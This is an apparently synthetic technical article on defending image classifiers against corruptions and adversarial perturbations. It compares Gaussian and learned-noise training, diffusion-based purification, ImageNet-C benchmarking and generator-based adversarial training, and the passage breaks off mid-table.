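# Training classifiers on generated noise versus purifying their inputs

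## Perturbed inputs and the two places to defend a classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's parameters on labelled pictures until its labels mostly match the given ones. The network then does well on new pictures of the same kind, but it can do very badly on pictures that differ in ways a person would hardly notice or would ignore. A defender can corrupt the pictures used in training, or run each picture through a second model that cleans it before the classifier labels it.

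Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a bicycle, but labels the same scene "fountain" when it is photographed through falling snow. Now suppose an attacker with a copy of the classifier shifts each colour value in the original photograph by an amount too small for anyone to see, and the label changes to "toaster". A person would call both pictures a bicycle. Unlike the snow, the attacker's change is computed for this particular picture and network, and it may do nothing when added to another photograph.

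In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) distinguish common corruptions, such as snow, fog, sensor noise and compression artefacts, from adversarial perturbations, which are minimal changes designed to fool a network. They argue that common corruptions are often more relevant in practice, citing the example of a driverless car in hail or a sandstorm.

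### Average case and worst case

The usual formulas come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let f be the classifier, x a picture and y its correct label. Let C be a set of corruption functions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Then

corruption robustness = E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ], with c drawn from C

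adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Corruption robustness is the probability that a classifier still labels an input correctly after a randomly drawn corruption. Adversarial robustness is the worst case over every change δ smaller than a small budget b. Taken literally, the formula applies a single δ to the whole dataset, but attackers usually compute a new δ for each picture, which moves the minimum inside the probability and makes the test harder. The gap between average and worst case is large. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that undefended modern classifiers often have accuracy near zero under attack, even at very small budgets.

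The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change δ. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. In an image of four grey pixels with values from 0 to 255, the change (3, −4, 0, 0) has an ℓ2 norm of √(9 + 16) = 5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4. The change (4, 4, 4, 4) has the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of 8. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can therefore change every pixel a little, while an attacker with an ℓ2 limit must choose between changing a few pixels a lot and changing many pixels very little.

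For real images, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the same perturbation can differ greatly. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 of the full pixel range. Shifting every value by that amount gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues use ℓ2 budgets between 0.5 and 3 on images of that size. A claim of robustness "at 0.5" therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale. Snow exceeds both kinds of budget because a white flake over a dark tyre changes those pixels by nearly the full range, so a guarantee for small norms does not cover such weather.

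### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and ImageNet-C

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly with the whole defence running. Including the defence matters when it alters inputs, because the alteration can itself cause errors. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) defines the metric in the same way, as a check on the damage that purification does to clean images. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier reaches 88.6% on its own, and 82.8% on a sample of 1,000 test images when their defence adds a moderate amount of noise to each image and then removes it.

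Robust accuracy is the share of perturbed pictures that the classifier labels correctly under a stated corruption or attack. It can be measured directly for corruptions, but for attacks the measured value is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might find a harmful δ that the tested one missed.

ImageNet-C is the standard test for corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five severities. To make the corruptions comparable, the benchmark sums a classifier's error over the five severities of each one, divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and averages the 15 ratios into a mean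 corruption error. ResNet-50, a common reference network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 0.55. Its mean corruption error is 76.7% of AlexNet's, so its advantage on clean images carried over only in part to corrupted ones.

Many later papers instead report plain accuracy at the highest severity, level 5. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ResNet-50's accuracy on this measure falls from 76.6% on clean ImageNet to 18.7% on ImageNet-C. Severity 5 may not be a fair test, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the corruption often hides the object completely.

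ImageNet-C is meant to test models on corruptions they have never met. Its rules therefore bar researchers from training on those corruptions, which include Gaussian and shot noise, but allow training on other distortions. For recent models, the corruptions are no longer new. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found similar blur, noise and JPEG artefacts in LAION, a vast set of images scraped from the web, and saw ImageNet-C scores level off across the models they tested. A high score may therefore reflect exposure rather than general tolerance. Even so, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, visibly loses accuracy under Gaussian noise from severity 3 and under shot noise from severity 4, according to *SwordBench*.

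### Changing the classifier or changing its input

Write θ for the classifier's parameters and g for a purifier, the model that cleans inputs. The two defences then replace the original prediction f_θ(x) as follows:

noise training: f_θ(x) becomes f_θ′(x)

purification: f_θ(x) becomes f_θ(g(x))

In noise training, the defender corrupts some or all of the training images with a fixed noise source or a trained generator, and the classifier learns new parameters θ′. Nothing is added at test time. In purification, the classifier keeps its old parameters and every input first passes through the purifier g. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) stress in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that a purifier can be trained without knowledge of the attack or the classifier, so a defender can put it in front of an existing classifier.

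Noise training relies on the training noise resembling the perturbations the classifier will later face. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They built 512 training schemes from nine basic image transformations. For each scheme, they used a trained network's internal features to measure the distance between each test corruption and the scheme's nearest sample. Schemes with closer samples tended to have lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They then chose new corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on these, though some still beat ordinary training.

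The resemblance can be loose, however. Training on overlaid, shifted copies of a picture, which look like motion blur, helped against motion blur. Similar noise can also be rare in training. In one experiment, the error on impulse noise (scattered wrong-coloured pixels) stayed low until almost none of this noise was left in the training mixture. Rusak and colleagues report that well-tuned Gaussian noise helps even against corruptions that are not noise, so the assumption holds only to a degree.

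A purifier has to remove the perturbation and keep the information that identifies the class, but a model that erases more of the image erases more of both. Nie and colleagues expect purification to work against attacks because an adversarial perturbation is small, local structure, while the class depends on global shape. By that reasoning, snow should be harder to handle because it is neither small nor faint. Gao and colleagues, who purify corrupted rather than attacked images, describe the same trade-off and note that information about the class is commonly entangled with information about the corruption.

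### Adversarial training and noise generators

The reference point for defences against attackers is adversarial training, which also changes the classifier's parameters but uses perturbations that the defender computes for each training picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

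L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and S is the set of allowed changes, for instance all δ with an ℓ∞ norm below a budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change in S that raises the loss most for a given picture and parameters. The outer minimum is training on the pictures changed this way. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. It starts at a point in S, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into S if it is outside, and repeats.

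Each repetition requires another forward and backward pass through the network for every picture during training, which is why the method takes so much computation. *NADD* (2026) notes that it is also weak against attacks that differ from those used in training. Unlike random noise, though, the objective accounts for every change in the chosen S, so if the true inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed change can fool the classifier on it.

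A defender can train one noise generator for all pictures instead of searching for a separate perturbation for each. The generator may learn a distribution of perturbations, which is sampled without reference to the picture, or a mapping that takes a picture and returns an altered one. Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training learns a distribution. A small network turns random numbers into noise of a fixed ℓ2 size, and is trained to produce noise that raises the classifier's error. The maximum is now over the generator's parameters rather than over δ. A generator of this kind is a weaker attack than a search for each picture, because no single distribution can harm every picture as much as a change computed for each one. A classifier that withstands it has shown that it tolerates harmful noise on average, which is close to what common corruptions require but well short of what is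 needed against an attacker.

### What a diffusion model does

Many recent purifiers are diffusion models, networks that learn to undo Gaussian noise. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, noise enters a picture x₀ over 1,000 small steps. A schedule of constants β₁ to β₁₀₀₀, rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, fixes how much enters at each. There is no need to run the steps one by one, because a closed formula gives the picture at any step t:

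xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ). With these constants, ᾱ₁₅₀ is about 0.79, so the noisy picture at step 150 is 0.89 · x₀ + 0.46 · ε. By step 1,000 the weight on the original is below 0.01, so the picture is almost entirely noise.

For training, Ho and colleagues take a clean picture, pick t at random, add the noise, and have a network ε_θ guess the noise from the result. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖². Guessing the noise is equivalent to guessing the clean picture, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, because rearranging the formula turns one guess into the other:

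x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

Diffusion purification adds noise to the input image up to some step, called the diffusion time, and then denoises it. The example at step 150 shows why this can work. The Gaussian noise at that step is roughly eight times as large as an adversarial shift of 8/255 and hides it, but the outline of a bicycle is still visible. Nie and colleagues' purifier uses that step by default on ImageNet, and *LightPure* (2024) gives the range needed for purification as 7.5% to 15% of the full schedule.

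One-step denoising computes x̂₀ once and returns it. Many-step denoising uses x̂₀ only to move from xₜ to the slightly less noisy xₜ₋₁, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until t = 0. Many steps give sharper pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that under heavy noise the sharp details were often invented, and that standard classifiers did better on the blurrier but more faithful one-step result. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the same for labelling each pixel of a scene, where a flower pot and a person reading disappeared after many steps.

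The fresh noise added during denoising seems to hurt accuracy more than the number of steps does. When Carlini and colleagues switched to a many-step method that adds no noise, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on heavily noised pictures rose from 35.8% with one step to 53.8%, though the method needed 35 network evaluations instead of one. The ranking of one-step and many-step denoising can change again under attack, since *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* finds that more denoising steps can raise robust accuracy.

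### What a defender needs to know before choosing

The choice depends first on which perturbations to expect. An open upload form can receive images with any kind of perturbation, but a factory camera with a known sensor and lens produces corruptions that an engineer can imitate in training. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that a rough imitation is enough.

It also matters whether someone will attack on purpose, and how much that person can learn about the defence. Robust accuracy can be far higher against an attacker who knows only the classifier than against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the whole system, including the purifier and its randomness. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that earlier purifiers usually performed worse than adversarial training, particularly against attackers with that knowledge.

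Some defenders cannot retrain a classifier because they bought it, lack its training data, or run dozens of models, too many to retrain individually. This rules out noise training but still allows purification.

The drawback of purification is delay. A noise-trained classifier runs as fast as the original if the architecture is the same. Carlini and colleagues' system, which uses a single denoising step, takes 1.5 seconds per ImageNet picture on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is too slow for a braking system but acceptable for labelling an archive overnight.

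## Training on Gaussian noise and on the output of a noise generator

In 2020, Rusak and colleagues started with the simplest source of training noise, a random number generator. They took a ResNet-50 that already classified ImageNet well and trained it further on pictures with added Gaussian noise. They then replaced the fixed noise with the output of a trained noise generator. Several groups had already tried Gaussian noise and concluded that it protects a classifier against little except noise, so the first step needs as much explanation as the second.

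### The Gaussian baseline

The training objective is

min over θ of E [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here δ contains an independent Gaussian number for each of a picture's 150,528 colour values, and σ is the standard deviation of those numbers. L is the loss, as in adversarial training. Noise can push a colour value outside its range of 0 to 1, so the clip function sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

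Rusak and colleagues add noise to half of the pictures in each batch, the group of pictures (70 in their runs) that the network processes before each parameter update. They leave the other half clean to preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures. They start from an already trained network instead of random parameters. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, begins at 0.001, the value at which the original training ended, and drops once by a factor of ten. Training took between 30 and 90 passes through the dataset. Training from scratch for 120 passes gave worse results.

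They considered nine values of σ. ResNet-50 did best at about 0.5, which is strong enough to push a mid-range colour value out of range in 32% of draws, after which it is clipped to 0 or 1. ImageNet-C accuracy, averaged here over all five severities, rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Three of the fifteen corruptions are themselves noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). On the other twelve, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The largest gains among these were on glass blur (27% to 38%), pixelation (45% to 55%) and JPEG compression (53% to 62%). Accuracy stayed at 39% on contrast and dropped from 46% to 44% on fog.

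Rusak and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of noise levels, with σ drawn from 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, the levels ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise. It scored higher than the single-level classifier on the benchmark's Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but lower when the noise categories were excluded (45.2% against 47.1%). Since the mixture stops at 0.38, the lower score may come partly from weaker noise rather than from the mixing.

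*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) argues against a fixed σ, because a classifier trained at one noise level may memorise it and then fail on other noise. Its method draws σ from a distribution and adds a loss term for consistent predictions under noise. This is compatible with the 2020 result, in which the mixture did better on noise, because the 2021 method is aimed mainly at unfamiliar noise.

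In the 2020 comparison, Rusak's group chose the best σ by its score on ImageNet-C and then reported the result on the same benchmark, which is a weakness. The benchmark has extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise, spatter and saturation. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) checked this in their own experiments and got the same results when they tuned on the extra corruptions. Rusak's group also trained a classifier on speckle noise alone, which the benchmark's rules allow, and it reached 46.4%.

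### A network that searches for harmful noise

Gaussian noise has the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the classifier's weaknesses are. Adversarial noise training adjusts the distribution to the classifier. Write g_φ for the noise generator with parameters φ, and z for its input, one Gaussian random number per colour value. Its objective is

max over φ of E [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ = g_φ(z) and ‖δ‖₂ = ε

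The norm ε applies after clipping. Samples of δ are enough for training, without a formula for its distribution, because the gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier to δ and then to φ.

The generator has four convolution layers with 1×1 kernels. It applies the same calculation to each pixel separately, so the noise at one pixel cannot depend on the noise at its neighbours. It can still change the shape of the noise distribution, for instance by leaving most pixels almost untouched and changing a few of them a lot. It can also link the three colours within a pixel. The generator has only 983 parameters, compared with about 25.6 million in ResNet-50. A shortcut adds z directly to the output, and the initial parameters make the first noise Gaussian.

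Rusak and colleagues kept the noise at each pixel independent because ordinary adversarial training, which allows patterns across the whole image, had done badly on common corruptions. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below the plain network, and only 5.8% on images with fog, compared with the plain network's 45.8%.

Kireev and colleagues object that such tests used networks whose perturbation budgets suited attacks rather than corruptions. In their own tests, adversarial training with much smaller budgets raised accuracy from 74.6% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, but only from 47.5% to 48.4% on corrupted pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training therefore need not reduce robustness to corruptions, but on ImageNet pictures it helped far less than well-tuned Gaussian noise.

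In *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*, Panda and Roy (2019) multiply pictures by noise that they train to lower the classifier's loss rather than raise it. At test time, they keep multiplying by the averaged noise.

### Holding the noise to a fixed size

Because the noise has a fixed norm ε, the generator can raise the loss only by changing the kind of noise, not by making it stronger.

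Clipping can reduce the norm of the added noise. For example, the noise δ = (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5. If it is added to two colour values x = (0.9, 0.5), the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves a change of (0.1, 0.4) with a norm of 0.41. Scaling up the noise enlarges only the second change. To restore the norm, the scaling factor η must satisfy 0.1² + (0.4η)² = 0.5², which gives η ≈ 1.22 and a change of (0.1, 0.49).

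*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) shows how to compute the factor η that scales the noise for a whole image so that its norm is exactly ε after clipping. The squared change to each colour value grows in proportion to η² until the colour value reaches 0 or 1, and then it stays constant. The squared norm is therefore piecewise linear in η². The algorithm sorts the points where the linear segments meet, finds the segment that contains ε², and solves for η. The older method, binary search, is slower and blocks the gradient that the generator needs for learning.

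For the 1×1 generator, Rusak and colleagues set ε to 135, the average norm of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping to the colour range. Before clipping, the norm would be about 0.5 · √150,528 ≈ 194, so clipping reduces it by about 30%. They also tried increasing ε with the classifier's accuracy, but saw no improvement.

### The training loop

The generator and the classifier learn in alternation:

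1. Start with a trained classifier and a new generator.
2. Update the generator so that its noise raises the classifier's loss.
3. Update the classifier on a batch in which 50% of the pictures are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from earlier generators. In a batch of 70, this makes 35, 21 and 14 pictures.
4. Save the generator's state at regular intervals to supply that earlier noise.
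5. After every third of a pass through the data, train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier and let it replace the old one. Then continue from step 2.

Training lasted 80 passes and used about 240 generators. The alternation keeps the noise difficult, since a classifier soon learns to handle any single noise distribution. As in the Gaussian baseline, the clean half of the training data protects accuracy on clean inputs.

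The classifier also trains on earlier noise, a technique from reinforcement learning called experience replay. If it trained only on the newest noise, it could lose its tolerance of older noise, and the generator could then go back to an old pattern. Without replay, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, or from 47.7% to 46.5% excluding the noise categories. Both results without replay were below those of plain Gaussian training, which uses no generator.

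The restarts address a different failure, in which the generator gets stuck. Because it improves in small steps, it can settle on noise that causes more errors than any close variant but no longer causes many. A new generator can arrive at different noise. Rusak and colleagues call the restarts crucial, though they give no score for training without them.

A classifier trained on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions reached 51.1% on ImageNet-C and 47.3% without the noise categories, almost the same as the full procedure. The variety of the noise may therefore matter more than training the two networks against each other, since successive generators learned clearly different distributions.

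The size of the generator mattered little. A generator with one layer and 12 parameters reached 49.5%, about the same as fixed Gaussian noise. This is as expected, because a single linear layer can only turn Gaussian noise into other Gaussian noise, at most with correlated colour channels. Two layers raised the score to 50.8%. A fifth layer did not help, and clean accuracy with five layers was only 74.0%.

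### How much noise causes an error

Rusak and colleagues measured tolerance of noise by adding random noise to each test picture and increasing its strength until the classifier made an error. They recorded the ℓ2 norm of the noise at that point. They did this with Gaussian noise and with learned noise from four new generators, which they trained against each finished classifier. The table gives the median norms next to the accuracies.

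| Classifier (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | Median norm, Gaussian noise | Median norm, learned noise | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% | 39.0 | 15.7 | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 31.8 | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Generator, 1×1 kernels | 76.0% | 136.7 | 95.4 | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Generator, one 3×3 layer | 76.1% | – | – | 50.4% | 47.0% |

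Dividing a norm by √150,528 ≈ 388 gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value. The plain classifier tolerates a change of 39.0 / 388 ≈ 0.10, or about 26 steps on the 0–255 scale. The Gaussian-trained classifier tolerates 0.19 and the generator-trained one 0.35, or about 90 steps.

These changes were measured after clipping, so they are smaller than the noise originally drawn. With σ = 0.5, clipping leaves an average change of about 0.36 for a mid-grey value and 0.34 for a black one, so a change of 0.35 corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.5. The plain classifier fails at a σ of about 0.1, where clipping removes much less. Generator training therefore raised the tolerated σ about fivefold, although the norms differ only by a factor of 3.5.

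Learned noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise of the same size. The plain classifier fails under learned noise at a change of 0.04 per value, less than half the change at which it fails under Gaussian noise. Training on Gaussian noise raises the 0.04 to 0.08, and training on a generator's output raises it to 0.25. The 0.25 was measured with new generators, so the classifier did not just memorise the ones used in training. These results are for random noise. Under gradient attacks, both noise-trained classifiers did only somewhat better than the plain one.

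### What the generator adds on other corruptions

The large gain in noise tolerance hardly carries over to other corruptions. Without the noise categories, Gaussian training improved ImageNet-C accuracy by 4.8 points, and the generator added another 0.6. On the full benchmark the generator leads by 1.7 points, but about 1.2 of those come from the three noise categories, where it scored around 65% against 58% for Gaussian training. Rusak and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied over repeated runs, so a difference of 0.6 points may not be reliable.

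Results on other data and networks are consistent with these findings. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, both methods raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. With DenseNet-121, a smaller network, generator training raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 42.1% to 50.3%, but only from 44.0% to 46.8% on the twelve corruptions other than noise. AugMix, a method that blends ordinary image transformations and adds no noise, reached 50.4% on the same twelve corruptions with ResNet-50, well above generator training.

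Training on tuned Gaussian noise gives nearly all of the generator's benefit against blur and bad weather, and it takes only a few lines of code. The generator is worth its extra complexity mainly when the camera itself is noisy.

Snow is a partial exception. A snowflake covers several neighbouring pixels, and noise generated independently at each pixel almost never forms such a shape. Rusak and colleagues therefore replaced the 1×1 kernels in one layer of the generator with 3×3 kernels. Each noise value then depends on the random numbers at its own pixel and the eight around it, so the generator can make small blotches. This makes the noise more harmful at a given norm, so they lowered ε from 135 to 70 to keep the training about equally difficult. Accuracy on snow rose to 39%, compared with 36% for the 1×1 generator and 33% for the plain network. On defocus blur, however, accuracy was 44%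 against 47%, and average accuracy excluding the noise categories was no better than with Gaussian noise training.

Rusak's group also argued that the full score of 50.4% was fair because the blotchy noise differed enough from the benchmark's noise. They put the full scores of the Gaussian and 1×1 classifiers in brackets because those classifiers had trained on noise too similar to the benchmark's. Kireev and colleagues point out that the generator's shortcut passes Gaussian noise through to the output, so training still includes some of the test noise. The score without the noise categories is better for comparison because it avoids this dispute.

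### Why earlier noise training seemed not to generalise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, sorted ImageNet pictures into 16 broad classes and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted versions. The networks beat human observers on the exact distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level (6.25%) on pictures with uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

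The noise in that experiment was extreme, replacing up to 95% of the pixels in a training image and about 44% on average. With so much of a picture missing, a network probably gains most by learning what this particular noise looks like, which doesn't help against another kind. Rusak and colleagues identify the strength of the noise as the difference from their own work. Strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since noise with σ = 0.5 also pushes about a third of mid-grey values to the minimum or maximum.

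Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 network from scratch and added milder noise to every picture, with σ drawn between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy on the published ImageNet-C files rose modestly, from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues repeated the test with the same architecture and their own training recipe, and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.2%.

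Much of that contrast comes from the noise categories. Over the twelve other corruptions, the published figures average to a gain of 4.0 points for the older recipe and 5.4 for the newer one. On the three noise corruptions, the gains are 3.7 and 20.8 points. The 2019 network improved little on the benchmark's Gaussian noise, even though it had trained on Gaussian noise, because the benchmark's files are JPEG-compressed. When Ford and colleagues added the strongest Gaussian noise in memory, their network classified 57% of the pictures correctly. On the compressed files it classified 10% correctly, although a person can barely see the difference. It had learned the fine texture of uncompressed noise, which compression alters.

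In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) also added noise to every picture and trained from scratch. Their ResNet-50 lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy, and its corruption error relative to AlexNet, excluding the noise categories, fell only from 76.3% to 75.4%. They had chosen σ subject to a minimum clean accuracy, which favours weak noise. On the larger ResNet-200, a higher σ cut clean accuracy from 78.7% to 78.1% but reduced the corruption error further. To address this trade-off, they added noise only to a square patch, which leaves part of each picture clean. In Rusak's comparison, patch noise reached 43.7% accuracy excluding the noise categories, short of the 47.1% from whole-picture noise on half of the batch.

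These studies differ from the 2020 recipe in several ways at once, so none of them can show which difference matters most. Kireev and colleagues came closest by training ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes and varying the share of noisy pictures, with σ tuned separately for each share. Corruption accuracy was 46.7% with noise on every picture, slightly below the 47.5% of ordinary training, but 55.2% with noise on half of them. A network trained from scratch can therefore benefit from noise, but it needs clean pictures too. Training with noise on half the pictures lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 0.2 for Rusak's fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning may help mostly by preserving what the network had already learned.

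### Signs that a classifier has overfitted to its training noise

Kireev and colleagues call the underlying problem σ-overfitting, meaning that the classifier adapts to the strength of the training noise as well as its type. This happens because the norm of Gaussian noise over d values is close to σ√d, with a relative spread that shrinks as d grows. For an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, the norm before clipping is about 194 and typically varies by only 0.2%, so nearly all noisy copies of a picture lie on a thin shell around it. Training lowers the average loss on that shell but does not control the loss between the shell and the clean picture. Including clean pictures in the batch also trains the classifier to have low loss at the clean picture itself.

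The most direct check is to plot the loss against the strength of the test noise, starting at zero. The loss should rise with the noise. Kireev's CIFAR-10 network, trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, had its lowest loss just below 0.05 and a higher loss on weaker noise. Leaving half of each batch clean reduced the problem but did not always remove it. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the loss still had a local peak near σ = 0.2, about 1.6 times its value at σ = 0.45.

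This bump may explain an oddity in Rusak's measurements. One classifier was trained on Gaussian noise with a norm of about 135, but its median first error came at 74.8, or 0.19 per colour value. The test increases the noise from zero and stops at the first error, so it would detect a weak spot at intermediate strengths. For the generator-trained classifier, the figure was 136.7, almost exactly its training norm. But the two groups used different networks and data, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

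Saving the noisy test pictures as JPEG files and classifying them again is an even easier check. A drop like the one from 57% to 10% means that the classifier depends on details of the noise that any camera or website would alter. Researchers should also report scores for noise separately from scores for other corruptions, and check fog and contrast individually. In Ford and colleagues' uncompressed test, the average score rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but the score for fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0% and the score for contrast fell from 45.2% to 39.0%.

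When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every ImageNet training image, the best σ was 0.001, the smallest they tried, and even that did slightly worse than training without noise. If a search for σ ends at the smallest value tried, the first thing to change is the share of training images left clean.

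## Choosing another generator: networks that deform, restyle or partly regenerate images

Networks that output whole images can bend outlines, replace textures and add shadows, which noise drawn separately at each pixel cannot do. But a network that can redraw a bicycle can also erase it, so choosing a network takes more thought than tuning the noise level σ.

The designs differ in four ways. The generator may receive the training picture, the classifier's gradient for that picture, or only random numbers. It may train against the classifier, as in adversarial noise training, or stay fixed. Each design also needs a way to limit how far the generator changes a picture and a way to make sure that the old label still fits the result. For faint pixel noise, keeping the norm of the change small is enough for both. For larger changes, the norm is a poor guide to whether the label still fits. Moving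 a photograph two pixels to the left gives a larger pixel norm than painting over the one stroke that separates a 7 from a 1, but only painting over the stroke changes the class.

### Generators that learn to attack

The earliest designs were meant to replace the slow gradient search of adversarial training with a network that produces a perturbation in one forward pass. A second motive, given in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), is that multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity and a generator might explore more of the possible perturbations.

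Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, fed their generator a gradient instead of a picture. Let p_y(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Its gradient Δ with respect to the picture gives, for every colour value, how fast that probability changes when the value changes. The generator g_φ turns Δ into a perturbation, and the two networks take turns, one update each:

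generator: min over φ of E [ p_y(x + g_φ(Δ)) + c · ‖g_φ(Δ)‖₂² ]

classifier: min over θ of E [ ½ L(f_θ(x), y) + ½ L(f_θ(x + g_φ(Δ)), y) ]

The constant c determines how heavily the loss penalizes strong perturbations. If the generator leaves the image unchanged, its loss is at most 1, since p_y is a probability, so a perturbation whose penalty exceeds 1 is always worse than none. With c = 0.25, that rules out norms above 2. This limit is soft and hard to set. Lee and colleagues report that the generator produces huge, trivial perturbations if c is too low and none if c is too high.

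The tests used small networks that reached about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 classes) without any defence. At low strengths, the generator's perturbations did more damage than a one-step gradient attack of the same size. Classifiers trained against the generator were more accurate than those trained on one-step attacks, both under attack and on clean pictures. But the classifiers were tested only against one-step gradient attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform against a more persistent attacker.

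Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, dropped both the gradient and the penalty. Their generator receives the picture, and its last layer applies the tanh function, which squeezes every output value into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying by ε then gives a perturbation whose ℓ∞ norm cannot exceed ε. Both networks share one objective:

min over θ, max over φ of Σ [ L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · L(f_θ(x + ε · g_φ(x)), y) ]

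Wang and Yu set λ to 1, giving clean and perturbed pictures equal weight. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/256, their classifier reached 91.1% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 91.6% for ordinary training and 75.3% for adversarial training. Under a ten-step gradient attack, its accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 41.2% for adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training did better under the same kind of attack, with 92.9% accuracy compared with 87.1% for Wang and Yu's classifier.

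A later study, *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier* (Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud, 2023), extended the method but did not find more robustness than adversarial training with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Its best classifier kept 45.6% accuracy under a 100-step attack at 8/255 and 45.3% under 1,000 steps, so the robustness did not depend on the attack being short. But clean accuracy fell from about 81% to about 70%. The study used a smaller network and trained with perturbations of 16/255, twice as strong, which may account for part of the loss.

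### What the generator needs to know

On CIFAR-10, Wang and Yu also compared generators that take different inputs. They first trained each generator against a fixed, undefended classifier to see how well it could attack. Then they trained a new classifier together with each type of generator.

| Generator's input | Accuracy of an undefended classifier under its attack | Clean accuracy after joint training | Accuracy under a ten-step attack after joint training |
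|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, narrow network | 31.1% | 88.7% | 33.6% |
| Picture, wide network | 6.1% | 89.1% | 33.4% |
| Random numbers | 45.3% | 89.7% | 35.2% |
| Class label only | 11.2% | 88.7% | 37.7% |

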